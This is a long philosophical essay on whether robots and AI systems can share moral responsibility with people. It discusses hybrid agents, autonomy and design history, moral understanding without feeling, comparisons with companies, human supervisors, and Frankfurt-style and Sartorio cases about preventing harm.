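The philosopher Christian Neuhäuser gives the machine itself a role in bearing responsibility. According to Hakli and Mäkelä (2019), in *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents*, he holds that people and robots can form a hybrid agent, a collective that meets the conditions of moral agency. The robot, as a relatively autonomous part of this collective, then carries some responsibility for its own contribution. Hakli and Mäkelä reject this, because they think that something that cannot be a moral agent cannot be partly responsible either. (They also cite Hanson for the view that robots could be partly responsible, although he assigns responsibility only to the whole.)

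Neuhäuser's proposal needs a reason why a group's responsibility extends to each member. If a company is to blame for polluting a river, an accountant who had no way of knowing about the waste is not partly to blame, even though the company couldn't have operated without accountants. Human members are responsible because of what they knew and did. If a robot has to meet the same standard, being part of a hybrid agent doesn't make it responsible.

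In *How to Hold Mixed Human-AI Groups Responsible*, David Storrs-Fox places responsibility on the group. He starts from organisations such as Boeing and Britain's National Health Service (NHS), which many philosophers regard as agents with their own goals. He says an agent can be culpable only if it has some grasp of moral matters. A dog that dirties the carpet has no such grasp, and he assumes that AI systems don't either, at least for now. A group of people and AI systems can get this grasp from its human members. But the group is culpable for a particular action only if it could apply that grasp to the action, which requires people to play an appropriate role in bringing the action about.

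Suppose a hospital lets its software send orders straight to an automatic dispenser. The hospital employs people who understand why it is wrong to poison a patient, but none of them can apply that understanding to an order before the patient gets the drug. A pharmacist who had to approve each order could do so. Storrs-Fox does not yet specify which roles people must fill, so it is unclear whether a pharmacist who approves 500 orders an hour would be enough. The hospital could in any case be culpable for deciding not to have a pharmacist approve orders, since people made that decision.

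Storrs-Fox argues that the human members of a mixed group may not be blameable as a group, because they may not form an agent of their own. The left-handed employees of a company don't, for example, because they have no goals or coordination apart from the company's. He also thinks that each person's culpability may be very small when the harm is enormous, as in the scandal in which the NHS gave contaminated blood products to thousands of patients. Holding the mixed group responsible could then close some responsibility gaps, and he would like AI agents, as far as possible, to act only as members of such groups.

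This is a more plausible whole than Hanson's, because an organisation has procedures and goals and still exists when the inquiry begins, while a man and his gun have nothing comparable. Knudsen (2024), in *A Pluralist Approach to Joint Responsibility*, thinks the usual standard for groups is too strict, since people also resent groups that lack some of the capacities of a fully formed agent. That might allow looser combinations of people and machines to count as responsible. But people can resent things that don't deserve it, and it is much easier to justify holding a badly organised group responsible than one that cannot apply any moral understanding to what it does.

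### Devices that become part of a person

In *AI-Extended Moral Agency?*, Telakivi, Kokkonen and colleagues (2025) discuss a closer union of human and machine, in which devices called "AI-extenders" perform part of their user's own thinking. They don't consider a person with an extender a team, because the extender isn't autonomous and so doesn't collaborate. They ask whether such a device can change its user's status as a moral agent. They count a person as a moral agent only if she can choose freely, can deliberate about what she ought to do in light of moral reasons, and is motivated and able to act on the result.

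Their cases are hypothetical, though the technology for many of them exists. Riku cannot read other people's emotions, so he often fails to notice that he has upset someone. A helmet that detects emotions from faces and voices lets him take them into account, and he becomes responsible for his behaviour in situations where he used to have an excuse. Reko, who was already a moral agent, uses an assistant to plan his busy days. He comes to rely on it so much that his choices are no longer his own, and the device undermines his moral agency.

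Telakivi and colleagues notice that we describe the two cases differently. Riku and his helmet together seem to be the moral agent, whereas Reko seems to be a moral agent whose device hinders him. They suggest that this difference may be justified if we identify an agent by the capacities that make it one, because Riku's helmet contributes to those capacities while Reko's device interferes with them.

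It is less clear what this view implies when a useful device makes a mistake. Suppose the helmet misclassifies a grieving woman's expression as cheerful, and Riku makes a joke that hurts her. If the helmet is part of him, the mistake seems to be his own, but if it is an instrument that failed, he has an excuse, like someone whose hearing aid cut out. Either way, Riku should apologise, and the helmet affects how responsible he is but is not itself to blame.

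### What blame would require of the people

People who blame someone usually expect a response, such as an explanation, an apology or a change in behaviour. When they blame a whole, its human members have to respond. After the inquiry into the infected blood scandal reported, the prime minister and the chief executive of NHS England apologised on behalf of the state and the NHS. They could do this because their offices allowed them to speak for those institutions.

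Most of Hanson's extended agencies have no such offices. He says that they form for a task and dissolve when it is finished. After a shooting, the police take the gun, and only the man is left to answer. Blaming the man-with-a-gun then amounts to blaming the man for what he did with the gun, which people already do.

Eurotransplant is different, because its staff could have more to answer for if the institution is blamed than if they are blamed one by one. If the ranking kept passing over patients in remote regions, those patients could demand a justification for the rule about distance, even from officials who had no part in writing it. Somebody would also need the authority to change the program. But these demands fall on an organisation and the people who run it, and they would be much the same if clerks drew up the lists on paper.

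Hanson hopes that people who see themselves as parts of larger wholes will treat others and the environment better. He gives no evidence for this, and the opposite seems at least as likely. A doctor could say that the ward as a whole had harmed the patient, and feel less need to explain why she hadn't checked his kidneys. Hanson leaves it unclear whether his view allows this excuse. He says everyone would agree that both men in his murder case are responsible, but also that the responsibility lies with the whole and should not be limited to any part of it. If the two men are still fully to blame, counting the car as part of the whole doesn't change what anyone owes the victim's family, but if they are less to blame, using a car has given them an excuse.

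## The view that only moral agents can hold any share

Some philosophers hold that only a moral agent can bear any moral responsibility. They therefore deny that a machine partner can have its own share of responsibility, and that a whole that includes a car or a gun can be responsible. In *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility*, Hakli and Mäkelä (2016) argue that the way robots come to have their goals prevents them from being moral agents. In later work, they add that anything that cannot be a moral agent cannot be even partly responsible.

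Most arguments against responsible machines are simpler. A philosopher picks a capacity, says that moral responsibility requires it, and points out that robots lack it. Daniel Dennett requires higher-order mental states, such as beliefs about one's own desires, and saw little evidence of them in existing robots. Raffaele Rodogno requires feelings and an understanding of when they are appropriate. Hakli and Mäkelä think this is a good strategy, but that engineers can reply that they will build the missing capacity into the next generation of robots. Hakli and Mäkelä therefore imagine a robot that is conscious, has emotions, foresees the consequences of its actions and adopts the values it believes are supported by the best reasons. They argue that even this robot might not be a moral agent.

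An artificial agent might still lack autonomy. Engineers call a car autonomous if it can perceive its surroundings, learn from experience and act without an operator. By autonomy, moral philosophers usually mean self-government, which includes the ability to reflect on one's desires and endorse or change them. Hakli and Mäkelä think that responsibility requires autonomy in this second sense, and that whether an agent has it depends partly on the agent's past.

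### Ann, Beth and the dean

They take this idea from the philosopher Alfred Mele, who illustrated it in 1995 with a story about two colleagues. Ann does philosophy twelve hours a day, seven days a week, and enjoys nearly all of it. Beth is just as talented, but she has concluded after years of reflection that many other things matter more. Their dean tries to persuade Beth to be like Ann. When that fails, he secretly hires psychologists to find out what makes Ann so productive, and brainwashers to give Beth the same values and erase the competing ones. Beth now works as hard as Ann and loves it. If she reflects on her new values, she endorses them, just as Ann would endorse hers.

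Mele concludes that Ann is autonomous and Beth is not. Because their present minds are alike in every relevant way, the difference must lie in how they acquired their values.

According to Mele, a person holds a value authentically only if she isn't compelled to hold it, unless she arranged the compulsion herself. A value is compelled if her own psychology prevents her from taking the steps that would let her get rid of it or greatly weaken it. The exception covers cases like a smoker who pays a hypnotist to give her a permanent disgust for cigarettes, which is still her own even if she can't get rid of it.

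A robot may seem unlike Beth because it had no earlier values for anyone to erase. Mele considers a case of this kind, in which a devil creates an agent with values it cannot shed. The devil hasn't overridden the agent's control over its mind, because the agent didn't exist before then, but Mele still regards some of these values as compelled.

Hakli and Mäkelä think robots are in this position, including robots that learn. A learning robot may behave in ways that surprise its designers, but it needs some goal before it has any motivation to learn. In reinforcement learning, for example, a program learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward, and its designers write the function that determines the reward. Hakli and Mäkelä treat this function as something the robot values and cannot give up. Whatever the robot learns afterwards serves a goal that someone else gave it, which undermines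 its responsibility for the resulting actions.

They contrast the robot with a boy who adopts the values of his tyrannical father, a soldier, and becomes a mercenary. After a few years of killing he grows uneasy, goes through a crisis, gives up nearly everything he believed in and becomes a peace activist. The story is easy to believe of a human being, but they doubt that we can even imagine it of a robot.

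### Whether human beings pass the test

People don't choose their genes or their upbringing either. Hakli and Mäkelä accept that outside factors may completely determine a person's character. They reply that responsibility depends on the kind of process involved, and they think programming is closer to the dean's brainwashing of Beth than to an ordinary childhood.

This reply is hard to reconcile with their claim that compulsion need not come from an agent. If that claim is right, it can't matter that engineers gave the robot its values on purpose. But babies are born wanting food, comfort and relief from pain, and hardly anyone can later shed these wants. By Mele's condition the wants look compelled, yet a man who steals a coat to keep warm is still to blame, even though he never chose to dislike the cold. Some values that come from upbringing are just as fixed. If a couple raise their daughter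 to be so honest that she could never become a liar, and she tells the truth even though she will lose her job for it, most of us would still give her credit.

Human autonomy therefore can't come from having no compelled values at all. A better explanation is that people have many values, which can conflict, and can use some to criticise others. The mercenary could turn against what his father taught him because he also cared about the suffering he caused. A robot with a single fixed objective has no other values with which to criticise it, so Hakli and Mäkelä's argument works well against such a robot. A robot that had many competing inclinations and could revise most of them in light of the rest would be much more like the mercenary, even if engineers had supplied every one of them.

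There is also a technical difficulty, since in many systems engineers use the reward function only during training, and the finished program runs without it. The reward leaves the program with tendencies, much as a teacher's praise may leave a pianist with habits that remain after she has stopped caring about it. One would have to show separately that these tendencies amount to values and that the program cannot shed them.

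*Designing responsible agents* rejects the argument from history altogether. It compares robots with the "design cases" in philosophical debates about free will, stories about people who seem not to be responsible because somebody planned their characters in advance. It concludes that every mainstream theory of responsibility allows a designed agent to be responsible, although such an agent would be much harder to build under some theories than under others. Under a theory that looks only at an agent's present abilities, the designers would only have to give the agent the right abilities. Under a theory like Mele's, they would also have to leave the agent able to give up what they had built in.

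Hakli and Mäkelä describe their aim as diagnostic. They want to find support for the common intuition that robots are not responsible in the way that people are, and they don't claim to have settled the matter. Their argument gives a good reason to doubt that a machine is responsible if it can never question its main goal, but a machine isn't necessarily like that just because it was engineered.

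### Why there is no partial share without moral agency

*Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* defends a conditional claim as its second step: if something is not a moral agent, it cannot be even partially responsible. This claim does not depend on Mele, so anyone who excludes robots from moral agency for another reason can accept it. On this view, moral agency is like being entered in a race. Entrants can finish first, third or last, but a spectator who runs the final mile gets no place, however fast she is.

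*Bad Arguments for Responsibility Sharing* (2018) examines three arguments that humans and machines share responsibility. Hakli and Mäkelä call all three invalid, meaning that the conclusion could be false even if the premises were true.

Many abilities relevant to responsibility, such as control and foresight, come in degrees, and machines have some of them to some degree. The argument from gradual properties is that machines must therefore have some degree of responsibility. But something can depend on a gradual property without being gradual itself. The right to vote depends on maturity, which people gain gradually, yet a twelve-year-old does not have part of a vote. The argument works only if responsibility has no such threshold, which is the point in dispute.

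Discomfort with a responsibility gap is not evidence that a machine can fill it. The argument from responsibility gaps is that when no human meets the conditions for blame, the machine must be responsible, because somebody ought to be. Da Silva (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps*, describes a gap as a mismatch between what leading theories of responsibility can assign and what strong intuitions call for, and the intuitions, rather than the theories, may be wrong.

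Not everyone accepts the premise that no human is responsible. Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, argues that AI produces an abundance of responsibility rather than a gap. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) argues that the concept is defective and should be replaced by two narrower ones, one about what people can know and the other about control. Hakli and Mäkelä, by contrast, suspect that with some learning systems no individual or group of people has the knowledge and control that responsibility requires. They still refuse to assign the remaining responsibility to the machine, so their view leaves some gaps open.

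According to the argument from extended agency, a machine has a share of responsibility because it is part of a responsible whole, such as Hanson describes. The argument fails because the responsibility of a whole doesn't automatically extend to its parts, as with the accountant at the polluting company. *Socializing Responsibility* (2018) also argues that responsible agents can extend beyond a single person, but the extended agents it describes consist of several individuals, institutions or both. One could accept that such agents exist without concluding that a tool one member uses shares the blame.

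An invalid argument can still have a true conclusion, and some other argument might show that machines share responsibility.

### Children

Children are a good test of the argument from gradual properties, because their responsibility seems to grow gradually with their abilities. A one-year-old who pulls a vase off a table is not to blame. A six-year-old who bites his brother deserves a little blame, and a fifteen-year-old who does the same deserves more. If partly developed abilities can make a six-year-old partly responsible, one might expect them to make a machine partly responsible too.

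The one-year-old also has partly developed abilities, however. He can decide to reach for the vase and not the lamp, and he can stop. He bears no responsibility because he has no idea that it is wrong to break other people's things, and he would still not be to blame if he could predict exactly where the pieces would land. Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, says that toddlers are agents, since they can act, but not moral agents, since they lack moral concepts. The six-year-old has some of these concepts. He knows that biting hurts and that he shouldn't hurt his brother, although it is hard for him to stop himself at his age.

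There are two ways to describe the child. Moral agency may come in degrees, and he may have a modest amount of it. Or he may already be a moral agent in simple matters like biting but not in complicated ones like keeping a confidence, and his weak self-control may partly excuse him. Hakli and Mäkelä's conditional claim is compatible with both descriptions, because on either one he has some moral agency before he has any share of responsibility.

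The first description creates a problem for Hakli and Mäkelä's wider case. If moral agency comes in degrees, a robot could have a little of it, though far less than an adult. They raise this possibility and leave it open. Strasser assumes that some machines have a minimal form of moral agency. The example of the children suggests that she would need to find some understanding of right and wrong in those machines.

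### Whether moral understanding requires feeling

Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, argues that no algorithm can have such understanding, because algorithms feel nothing. Philosophers of mind use "zombie" for an imaginary being that is physically identical to a person and behaves like one but has no experiences. Véliz imagines a moral zombie, which gives to charity, keeps promises, betrays friends and insults strangers, all without joy, guilt or sympathy. She thinks algorithms already resemble moral zombies in a limited way, since they help decide who gets hired, sacked or jailed but experience nothing.

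Véliz argues that to understand what it means to inflict pain, one has to have felt pain. A being that feels nothing cannot value anything, and so cannot act for moral reasons. Suppose a robot sees a woman struggling with heavy shopping and offers to carry it. Véliz says the woman's aching arms are not a reason for the robot to help, because it has no desire to relieve them and no idea what the ache is like; it is following an instruction. An algorithm's "values" are at most items on a list, perhaps ranked by number.

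Véliz also examines eight things that philosophers have meant by autonomy, as listed by Nomy Arpaly. Most have little to do with being a moral agent. Acting without help, for example, can't be the test, because tornadoes do that. The two relevant senses are self-government and responsiveness to reasons, and Véliz thinks algorithms have neither. For example, some colleges in the United States charge high fees for diplomas that are worth almost nothing to employers, and the algorithms they use to find poor people who might enrol cannot judge whether this is decent.

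Part of this case is now less convincing. Véliz wrote that nobody can persuade an algorithm by giving it good reasons, and that one can only program it. People now argue with language models every day, and a model will often change its answer when someone points out a consideration it missed. It may also object to a harmful request. Véliz could still reply that the model only produces the words of someone who has seen a reason. But then she could no longer cite the model's behaviour as evidence, and the argument would depend entirely on the claim that moral understanding requires feeling.

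Semler denies that claim. She says a moral agent must be able to act, have moral concepts, respond to moral reasons and understand morality. In her view, none of these requires phenomenal consciousness, the felt quality of experience. Someone can believe that Switzerland is a country, and pack her passport because of it, without the belief feeling like anything. A teacher who wants a marker to write on the board need not feel any longing for it. Semler thinks a moral agent does need access consciousness, meaning that information in one part of its mind is available for memory and reasoning elsewhere, but a being without feelings could have that.

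This is easier to accept about beliefs and markers than about cruelty. People born unable to feel physical pain can still learn that it is wrong to burn someone, which suggests that a person can understand why causing a particular kind of suffering is wrong without having felt it. But these people know grief, fear and humiliation, and may understand pain by comparison. A machine without any feelings would have nothing to compare it with. The example weakens Véliz's remark about pain, but leaves open whether a being that had never minded anything could understand why suffering matters.

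Even if Semler's argument succeeded, it wouldn't show that present machines are responsible. She is not committed to saying that existing AI systems have concepts, and she suggests that moral concepts require at least the ability to tell moral rules, such as the rule against hitting, from conventions, such as the rule against wearing pyjamas to school. She claims that a lack of feeling would not by itself prevent a more capable machine from being responsible.

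### The comparison with companies

People often blame companies, even though companies have no feelings of their own. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List thinks AI systems can usefully be compared with companies. He defines an intentional agent as something that represents how things are, has goals, and acts on its environment to pursue those goals based on what it represents. Economists cannot explain companies' behaviour well without treating them as intentional agents. List argues that when we need to attribute a property to something to explain its behaviour, we are provisionally justified in believing that it has that property. Robots and other AI systems can also meet the conditions for intentional agency.

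List accepts that being an intentional agent is not enough for responsibility. A moral agent must meet further demands, and he points out that adult humans can reason about what they ought to do as well as how to get what they want. He tentatively concludes that AI systems, like companies, might under certain conditions be responsible moral agents. He proposes that regulators allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if engineers have made them function as moral agents, or if there is an arrangement to transfer liability to someone else, or both. If Hakli and Mäkelä are right, only the transfer of liability is available.

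Hakli and Mäkelä use the same comparison to argue for the opposite conclusion. They think a company isn't responsible in its own right, because its members choose its purpose, design its decision procedure, and keep control of everything they do on its behalf. They admit that this doesn't fully apply to robots, which at some point begin to act without continuous human control, so they add the argument from history. Readers who are confident that companies can be blamed will side with List, but for those who doubt it, the comparison may weaken the case that robots can be responsible.

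Companies also differ from robots in having members who have feelings and can understand moral reasons, and Storrs-Fox thinks a company can do either only through them. Suppose a shipping firm gradually replaced all its directors and employees with software, while its name, contracts and goals stayed the same. If it then dumped oil at sea, people would probably look for whoever had set it up. To the extent that this seems natural, our willingness to blame companies depends on the people inside them, and so gives less support to blaming a machine that has nobody inside.

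### Free will without a human history

In 2025 the philosopher Frank Martela applied similar reasoning to free will. He adopts List's account, on which free will requires acting intentionally, having real alternatives, and having one's intentions control what one does. Martela discusses Voyager, a program that uses a language model to play the computer game Minecraft. It sets itself tasks, makes plans and revises them when they fail. Martela argues that we can't explain Voyager's behaviour without assuming that it has goals, faces alternatives and acts on its intentions, and that it therefore has what he calls functional free will. He doesn't claim that it is conscious. List made a related proposal the same year, that an AI system counts as having free will if there are good explanatory reasons to regard it as an agent that chooses between alternatives and controls what it does.

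If these arguments succeed, critics can no longer dismiss a machine's responsibility by saying that it merely runs a program and could not have chosen otherwise. They can still object that the three conditions concern control and leave out moral understanding. A fox that gives up on one henhouse and tries another may well meet the conditions, but nobody thinks it has wronged the farmer.

The three conditions also do not distinguish Beth from Ann in Mele's example. After the brainwashing, Beth has goals, sees alternatives and acts on her intentions, so she has as much functional free will as Ann. If Mele is right that Beth is no longer autonomous, autonomy must require something more. Anyone who thinks the three conditions are enough must accept the defensible but not obvious view that Beth is as responsible for her new life as Ann is for hers.

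In 2021, Daniel Tigard asked what it would take to hold a machine responsible, and argued that contemporary theories of responsibility leave room for doing so in some ways. The approach is attractive because holding someone responsible covers several different practices, and a machine might be a suitable object of some but not all of them. In Shoemaker's terms, people might call a system's output careless without expecting the system to feel remorse.

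But people can treat something as responsible when it isn't, as when they swear at a printer. To support joint responsibility, the treatment would have to be appropriate, and the kind that makes most sense with machines is correction. If a prescribing system repeatedly selects the wrong drug, its makers can retrain it. Retraining changes what the system does in future, but so does recalibrating a scale, and neither requires the device to understand that it has done anything wrong. Correction could be more than maintenance if a system responded to the criticism itself and could either defend what it had done or accept that it was mistaken. A system that could do this would already have much of the understanding that the critics say is missing.

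### Which people bear the responsibility

If a machine can bear no share, any responsibility for the harm it helps to cause lies with people. Sven Nyholm suggests identifying the responsible people as we do when people act together. According to him, a self-driving car has supervised agency, meaning that it pursues goals and follows rules under an authority who can stop it or take over. He regards this as a form of collaboration between the car and its supervisors. *Instrumental Robots* (Köhler, 2020) explains Nyholm's view and argues against part of it.

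Nyholm's main comparison is a bank robbery by an adult and a child. The child holds the gun and does most of the work, but the adult is responsible, having started the robbery, because he supervises it and would give orders if necessary. Likewise, someone who supervises a car on autopilot is responsible for how it drives, even though the car does the driving. If the manufacturer monitors the car and keeps adjusting its software, the people there are responsible. To identify the responsible people, he asks who supervises the machine, who can start or stop it, whose preferences it follows, who is best placed to observe it, and who understands in broad terms how it works.

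On Nyholm's account, the car is a partner but has no share of the responsibility. Its being a partner only helps to identify which human is responsible. Nyholm differs here from Strasser, who holds that partnership together with minimal moral agency can give a machine some of the responsibility.

Köhler agrees with Nyholm about who is responsible in these cases but denies that the car and its driver are acting together. Even on Michael Bratman's account of joint action, which is more favorable to Nyholm's view than its main rivals are, each partner must intend that *they* act together. A car needs no such intention, because the journey will go just as well if the car aims to reach an address and the passenger aims to use it to get home. Margaret Gilbert's account would require the car to have obligations, and John Searle's would require it to be a living thing. Strasser would say that even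 Bratman's account requires too much, so Köhler's argument doesn't rule out partnership in her weaker sense.

Köhler's simpler alternative is that people are responsible for how they use instruments, some of which are agents. The police use dogs to find drugs, for example, and farmers use cats to keep down mice. A breeder who sells a guard dog must train it properly and warn the buyer about the risks, and a handler must keep it from attacking passers-by. If the dog mauls a child because one of them neglected these duties, that person is to blame, even though the dog chose to bite. Köhler thinks the same kinds of duties apply to AI, and that designers have stricter ones than breeders because they have more control over what they make. In the hospital ward, this would mean asking whether the makers had tested the system on patients with kidney disease, whether the hospital had told its doctors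 what the system could miss, and whether the doctor had checked what she was supposed to check.

This account also covers some harms that nobody could have foreseen in detail. Köhler says that a person who imposes a severe risk on an innocent person by pursuing a goal with a machine whose behaviour is undetermined is responsible when the harm occurs. But if the risk was small and reasonable and everyone took proper care, a patient may be hurt without anyone having neglected a duty. Köhler's approach then gives no obvious reason to blame anyone, and the case looks more like an accident.

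Identifying the responsible people also doesn't tell us how much responsibility each of them bears. Someone who buys a self-driving car chooses the destination, while the manufacturer decides how the car drives and may change this overnight. *The Retribution‑Gap and Responsibility‑Loci Related to Robots and Automated Technologies* (2019), a reply to Nyholm, accepts that such cars may not act independently of humans. It argues that worries about responsibility gaps are still justified, because it is often unclear how to distribute responsibility among the people involved, even once they have been identified. Nyholm leaves that question open.

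A human supervisor is sometimes less able to answer for the machine than these accounts suggest. In *Shared Responsibility for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Buddeberg (2026) writes that a supervisor would need to understand the system well enough to follow its proposals, be able to consider the moral and legal aspects of each decision, and have enough time to review it properly. Buddeberg says that if nobody can understand why a system reached a result, the supervisor cannot justify that result and can at best explain why people were using the system. The doctor who confirms a drug order can defend her decision to rely on the software, but perhaps not the software's choice of drug.

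Buddeberg thinks the debate focuses too much on liability for particular harms. In her view, responsibility also includes a duty of care for the future and a duty to justify one's actions to the people they affect. Drawing on Karl-Otto Apel, she argues that members of a society share a responsibility for discovering problems, discussing them publicly and making sure somebody deals with them. She also draws on Iris Marion Young, who held that everyone whose actions help to sustain an unjust structure shares responsibility for changing it, to an extent that depends on their position and power. Young applied this idea to sweatshops, and Buddeberg extends it to AI. One of her examples is the workers who label data for AI companies on short contracts, with long hours and pay at or below subsistence level. Many of them are in East Africa and South-East Asia.

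On Young's view even the workers share this responsibility. They have a part in ending their own exploitation, though they are not to blame for it, because they know the conditions at first hand and have the strongest motive to change them. This differs from joint responsibility for a past harm. If software has poisoned a patient, a shared duty to improve hospital software does not settle whom his family should blame. It may do more for the next patient, because doctors on many wards could compare their near misses and demand a change that none of them could have made alone. Machines cannot share this kind of responsibility either, because, on the majority view that Buddeberg reports, they lack freedom, higher-order intentions and the ability to act for reasons.

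### Machines that can intervene but are not moral agents

If only moral agents can hold a share of responsibility, a machine that isn't a moral agent does not gain a share by becoming better able to intervene. More control would give it more influence over the outcome, but it would be no more open to blame than a guide dog that could have stopped its owner and didn't.

The same is true of influence through people. If the prescribing system could lock the doctor out and cancel her order, it would have far more control than it gets from ticking a box in advance. On this view, its share of responsibility would be zero in both cases, so the answer to Strasser's question of whether a nudge counts as an intervention would not change that share.

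A machine's ability to intervene can still change what people are responsible for. If a car can brake by itself, its makers must make sure it brakes for cyclists as well as lorries, and a driver who knows about this feature may reasonably rely on it to some extent. Several of Nyholm's questions are about human intervention, namely who can take over or stop the machine.

The view that only moral agents can be responsible leaves open whether they must also have been able to intervene. The passenger who misreads the map is a moral agent, but it is still unclear whether she shares the blame for the crash if she noticed her mistake too late to do anything. If a machine one day met the conditions for moral agency, the same question would arise, and the answer would depend on what responsibility requires of anyone, human or not.

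## Whether each party must be able to change the outcome

Strasser's condition for sharing responsibility, that both partners could to some extent intervene, resembles an older principle that a person is morally responsible for what she has done only if she could have done otherwise. This principle accounts for many everyday excuses. For example, a lifeguard is not to blame for a drowning if she failed to reach the swimmer because somebody had locked her in the changing room. In 1969 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued that the principle is false. If he was right, people may share responsibility for a harm they had no power to prevent.

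### Frankfurt's argument and the main reply

Frankfurt imagined a man called Black who wants Jones to poison a rival. Black would prefer not to get involved, so he waits until Jones is about to make up his mind. If Jones is about to decide against the poisoning, Black will make him do it anyway, perhaps by tampering with his brain. But Jones decides to go ahead for his own reasons, and Black does nothing. Jones could not have done otherwise, because Black would have forced him to go ahead. Jones still seems fully to blame, since Black had no influence on what he did.

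Frankfurt concluded that having no alternative excuses people only if it is the only reason they acted as they did. The lifeguard stayed in the changing room because of the lock, but the poisoning did not happen because Black was present.

Robert Kane and David Widerker replied by asking how Black could know what Jones is about to decide. He would need an earlier sign, such as Jones blushing when he is going to go ahead. If the blush guarantees the decision, the decision was settled before Jones made it, and philosophers who think that free decisions cannot be settled in advance will not agree that Jones is responsible. If the blush doesn't guarantee the decision, Jones could blush and still change his mind when it was too late for Black to act, so he had an alternative. Frankfurt's defenders have since designed examples in which Black needs no sign, and the dispute continues.

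The reply is little help to anyone who thinks a machine can share responsibility. A driving program given the same inputs in the same state will normally issue the same command, so it lacks the last-moment freedom that Jones may have. If having an alternative requires that freedom, machines almost never have one. A machine can meet Strasser's condition only if "it could have braked" means something weaker, for example that the program was able to issue the command and would have issued it if the sensors had registered the cyclist.

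### Acting and standing by

John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza accept Frankfurt's conclusion about actions and distinguish two kinds of control. Suppose a learner turns right in a driving-school car with dual controls. The instructor wanted her to turn right and would have taken over if she had tried to go anywhere else. The learner has guidance control because the process that led to the turn was her own and responded to reasons. Given a good enough reason to go left, that process would at least sometimes have led her to try. She lacks regulative control, which also requires the power to make the car go another way.

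Fischer and Ravizza hold that guidance control is the kind of control that moral responsibility for an action requires. In *Moral Responsibility and Subverting Causes*, Taylor (2010) argues that neither their account nor Frankfurt's gives sufficient conditions for direct responsibility, meaning responsibility that doesn't derive from something the person did earlier.

Now suppose the right turn injures a cyclist whom both women had seen. The learner steered into him, and guidance control can explain her share of the blame. The instructor only sat there, so if she is also to blame, it is because she could have stopped the car and didn't. The power to intervene therefore matters more for someone who stands by than for someone who acts. A person supervising a self-driving car stands by while the machine acts, so the person's responsibility depends more on a real power to intervene.

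A case that Fischer and Ravizza discuss supports this. In Sartorio's retelling (*A good cause*, 2023), a strong swimmer sees a child drowning and is too lazy to help. He doesn't know that nearby sharks would have attacked him and prevented the rescue. Most philosophers who discuss the case think he is responsible for not trying to save the child but not for the child's death. The sharks had no more influence on his decision than Black had on Jones's, yet their presence seems to excuse him for the death. Frankfurt's argument is therefore more convincing for harms that people bring about than for harms they fail to stop.

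### Two factories and two buttons

When several parties are involved, it is less clear what it means for one of them to have been able to prevent the harm. *Higher-Order Responsibility* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) follows recent work in artificial intelligence and defines the ability to prevent strictly. An agent could have prevented an outcome if it had a strategy that would have prevented the outcome whatever the others did.

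In one example, two factories stand beside a river, where 15 kilograms of a pollutant will kill the fish. Each factory has 10 kilograms and both dump it. The fish die, but either factory could have saved them by holding back, so both are responsible. If the first factory had 20 kilograms and the second had 10, only the first would be responsible, because the fish would have died even if the second had held back.

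Sartorio (2004), in *How to Be Responsible for Something Without Causing It*, describes a case in which neither party can change the outcome alone. A chemical has leaked at a plant and will explode unless two workers in separate rooms press their buttons at the same moment. They have no time to contact each other, but both know what they are supposed to do. Each decides to keep reading a magazine, and the plant explodes. If either worker had pressed her button, the plant would still have exploded, because the other did not press hers. Sartorio thinks both are responsible for the explosion.

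The fish survive if at least one factory holds back, whereas the plant survives only if both workers press. Jiang and Naumov also consider a version with the same structure as the button case, in which each factory has 20 kilograms and the fish survive only if both hold back. If the factories decide simultaneously, neither can guarantee that the fish survive, so neither is responsible under the strict definition. Jiang and Naumov call this a responsibility gap and regard it as a sign that the definition is inadequate for group decisions.

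Sartorio's argument helps to show why. If each worker could excuse herself because the other didn't press, neither would be responsible for the explosion, although the plant would have been safe if both had pressed. It is hard to believe that two wrongs can excuse each other in this way. The argument directly shows only that somebody must be responsible, but since the workers are in exactly the same position, there is no reason to hold only one of them responsible.

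One way to keep the strict definition is to ask who was responsible for the gap. Suppose the factories that have 20 kilograms each take turns deciding, and the second can see what the first has done. If the first dumps its pollutant, nobody can guarantee that the fish will live. If the first had held back, the second could have saved them, and would have been responsible if it hadn't. Jiang and Naumov call the first factory second-order responsible, because it could have ensured that someone would be responsible for any harm. A programme chair who never assigned a reviewer to a paper is in a similar position when nobody reviews it. Jiang and Naumov prove that if *n* agents each act once, in sequence, at least one is responsible at some order no higher than *n*.

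This result is useful for designing procedures, but it doesn't help with the two workers, who act simultaneously. If the first had pressed her button, the second might still have read her magazine, and neither could have prevented the resulting explosion alone. So neither worker could guarantee that someone would be accountable. Another option is to blame the smallest group that could have prevented the harm, here the pair. Jiang and Naumov worry that group responsibility leads to a circle of blame, in which each member blames the others.

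### When the other party is a machine

Sartorio's second version of the case is more relevant to machines. An automatic mechanism, rather than a person in the other room, is supposed to press the second button. The worker again reads her magazine, but that button jams. Sartorio thinks that the worker is responsible for not trying to prevent the explosion but not for the explosion itself. Like the sharks, the jammed button is a piece of luck that excuses the worker even though she knew nothing about it.

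This seems to conflict with the case in which a rifle falling off a shelf replaced Ben, the second killer. That substitution left Anna as responsible as before, whereas replacing a lazy worker with a jammed button appears to excuse the other worker. But Anna fired a bullet that hit the victim, wherever the other bullet came from. The other worker is connected to the explosion only because she didn't help to stop it, and with the button jammed, her own help would have been useless.

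However, her help would have been just as useless with a lazy colleague, so usefulness can't be the whole explanation. Sartorio's explanation is that the explosion was caused by the failure of the two buttons to go down together, not by either worker's failure alone. When two people are in charge of the buttons, that joint failure depends entirely on their bad behaviour, so both are responsible for it, and through it for the explosion. When a mechanism has jammed, the joint failure depends partly on the jam, so the same reasoning doesn't make the remaining worker responsible.

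If Sartorio is right, a person's responsibility for failing to prevent a harm can depend on whether her partner is a moral agent. People who deny that machines are moral agents will then sometimes have to excuse the human partner too, at least for the outcome. But the human partner may still be responsible if another person caused the machine's failure. In *A good cause*, Sartorio adds a man who released the sharks so that nobody could rescue a drowning child. The child would have lived if the lazy swimmer had gone in and this man had left the sharks alone, so bad luck no longer explains the death. Sartorio finds it plausible that both are responsible. By the same reasoning, if the button jammed because an engineer had faked its safety test, the worker and the engineer could share responsibility for the explosion.

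The worker's responsibility then depends on the history of a button she never saw. She would deserve the same criticism for reading her magazine in every version of the case, and some people will conclude that only this criticism matters. But anyone who thinks people can be responsible for outcomes as well as choices has to accept that responsibility depends partly on luck.

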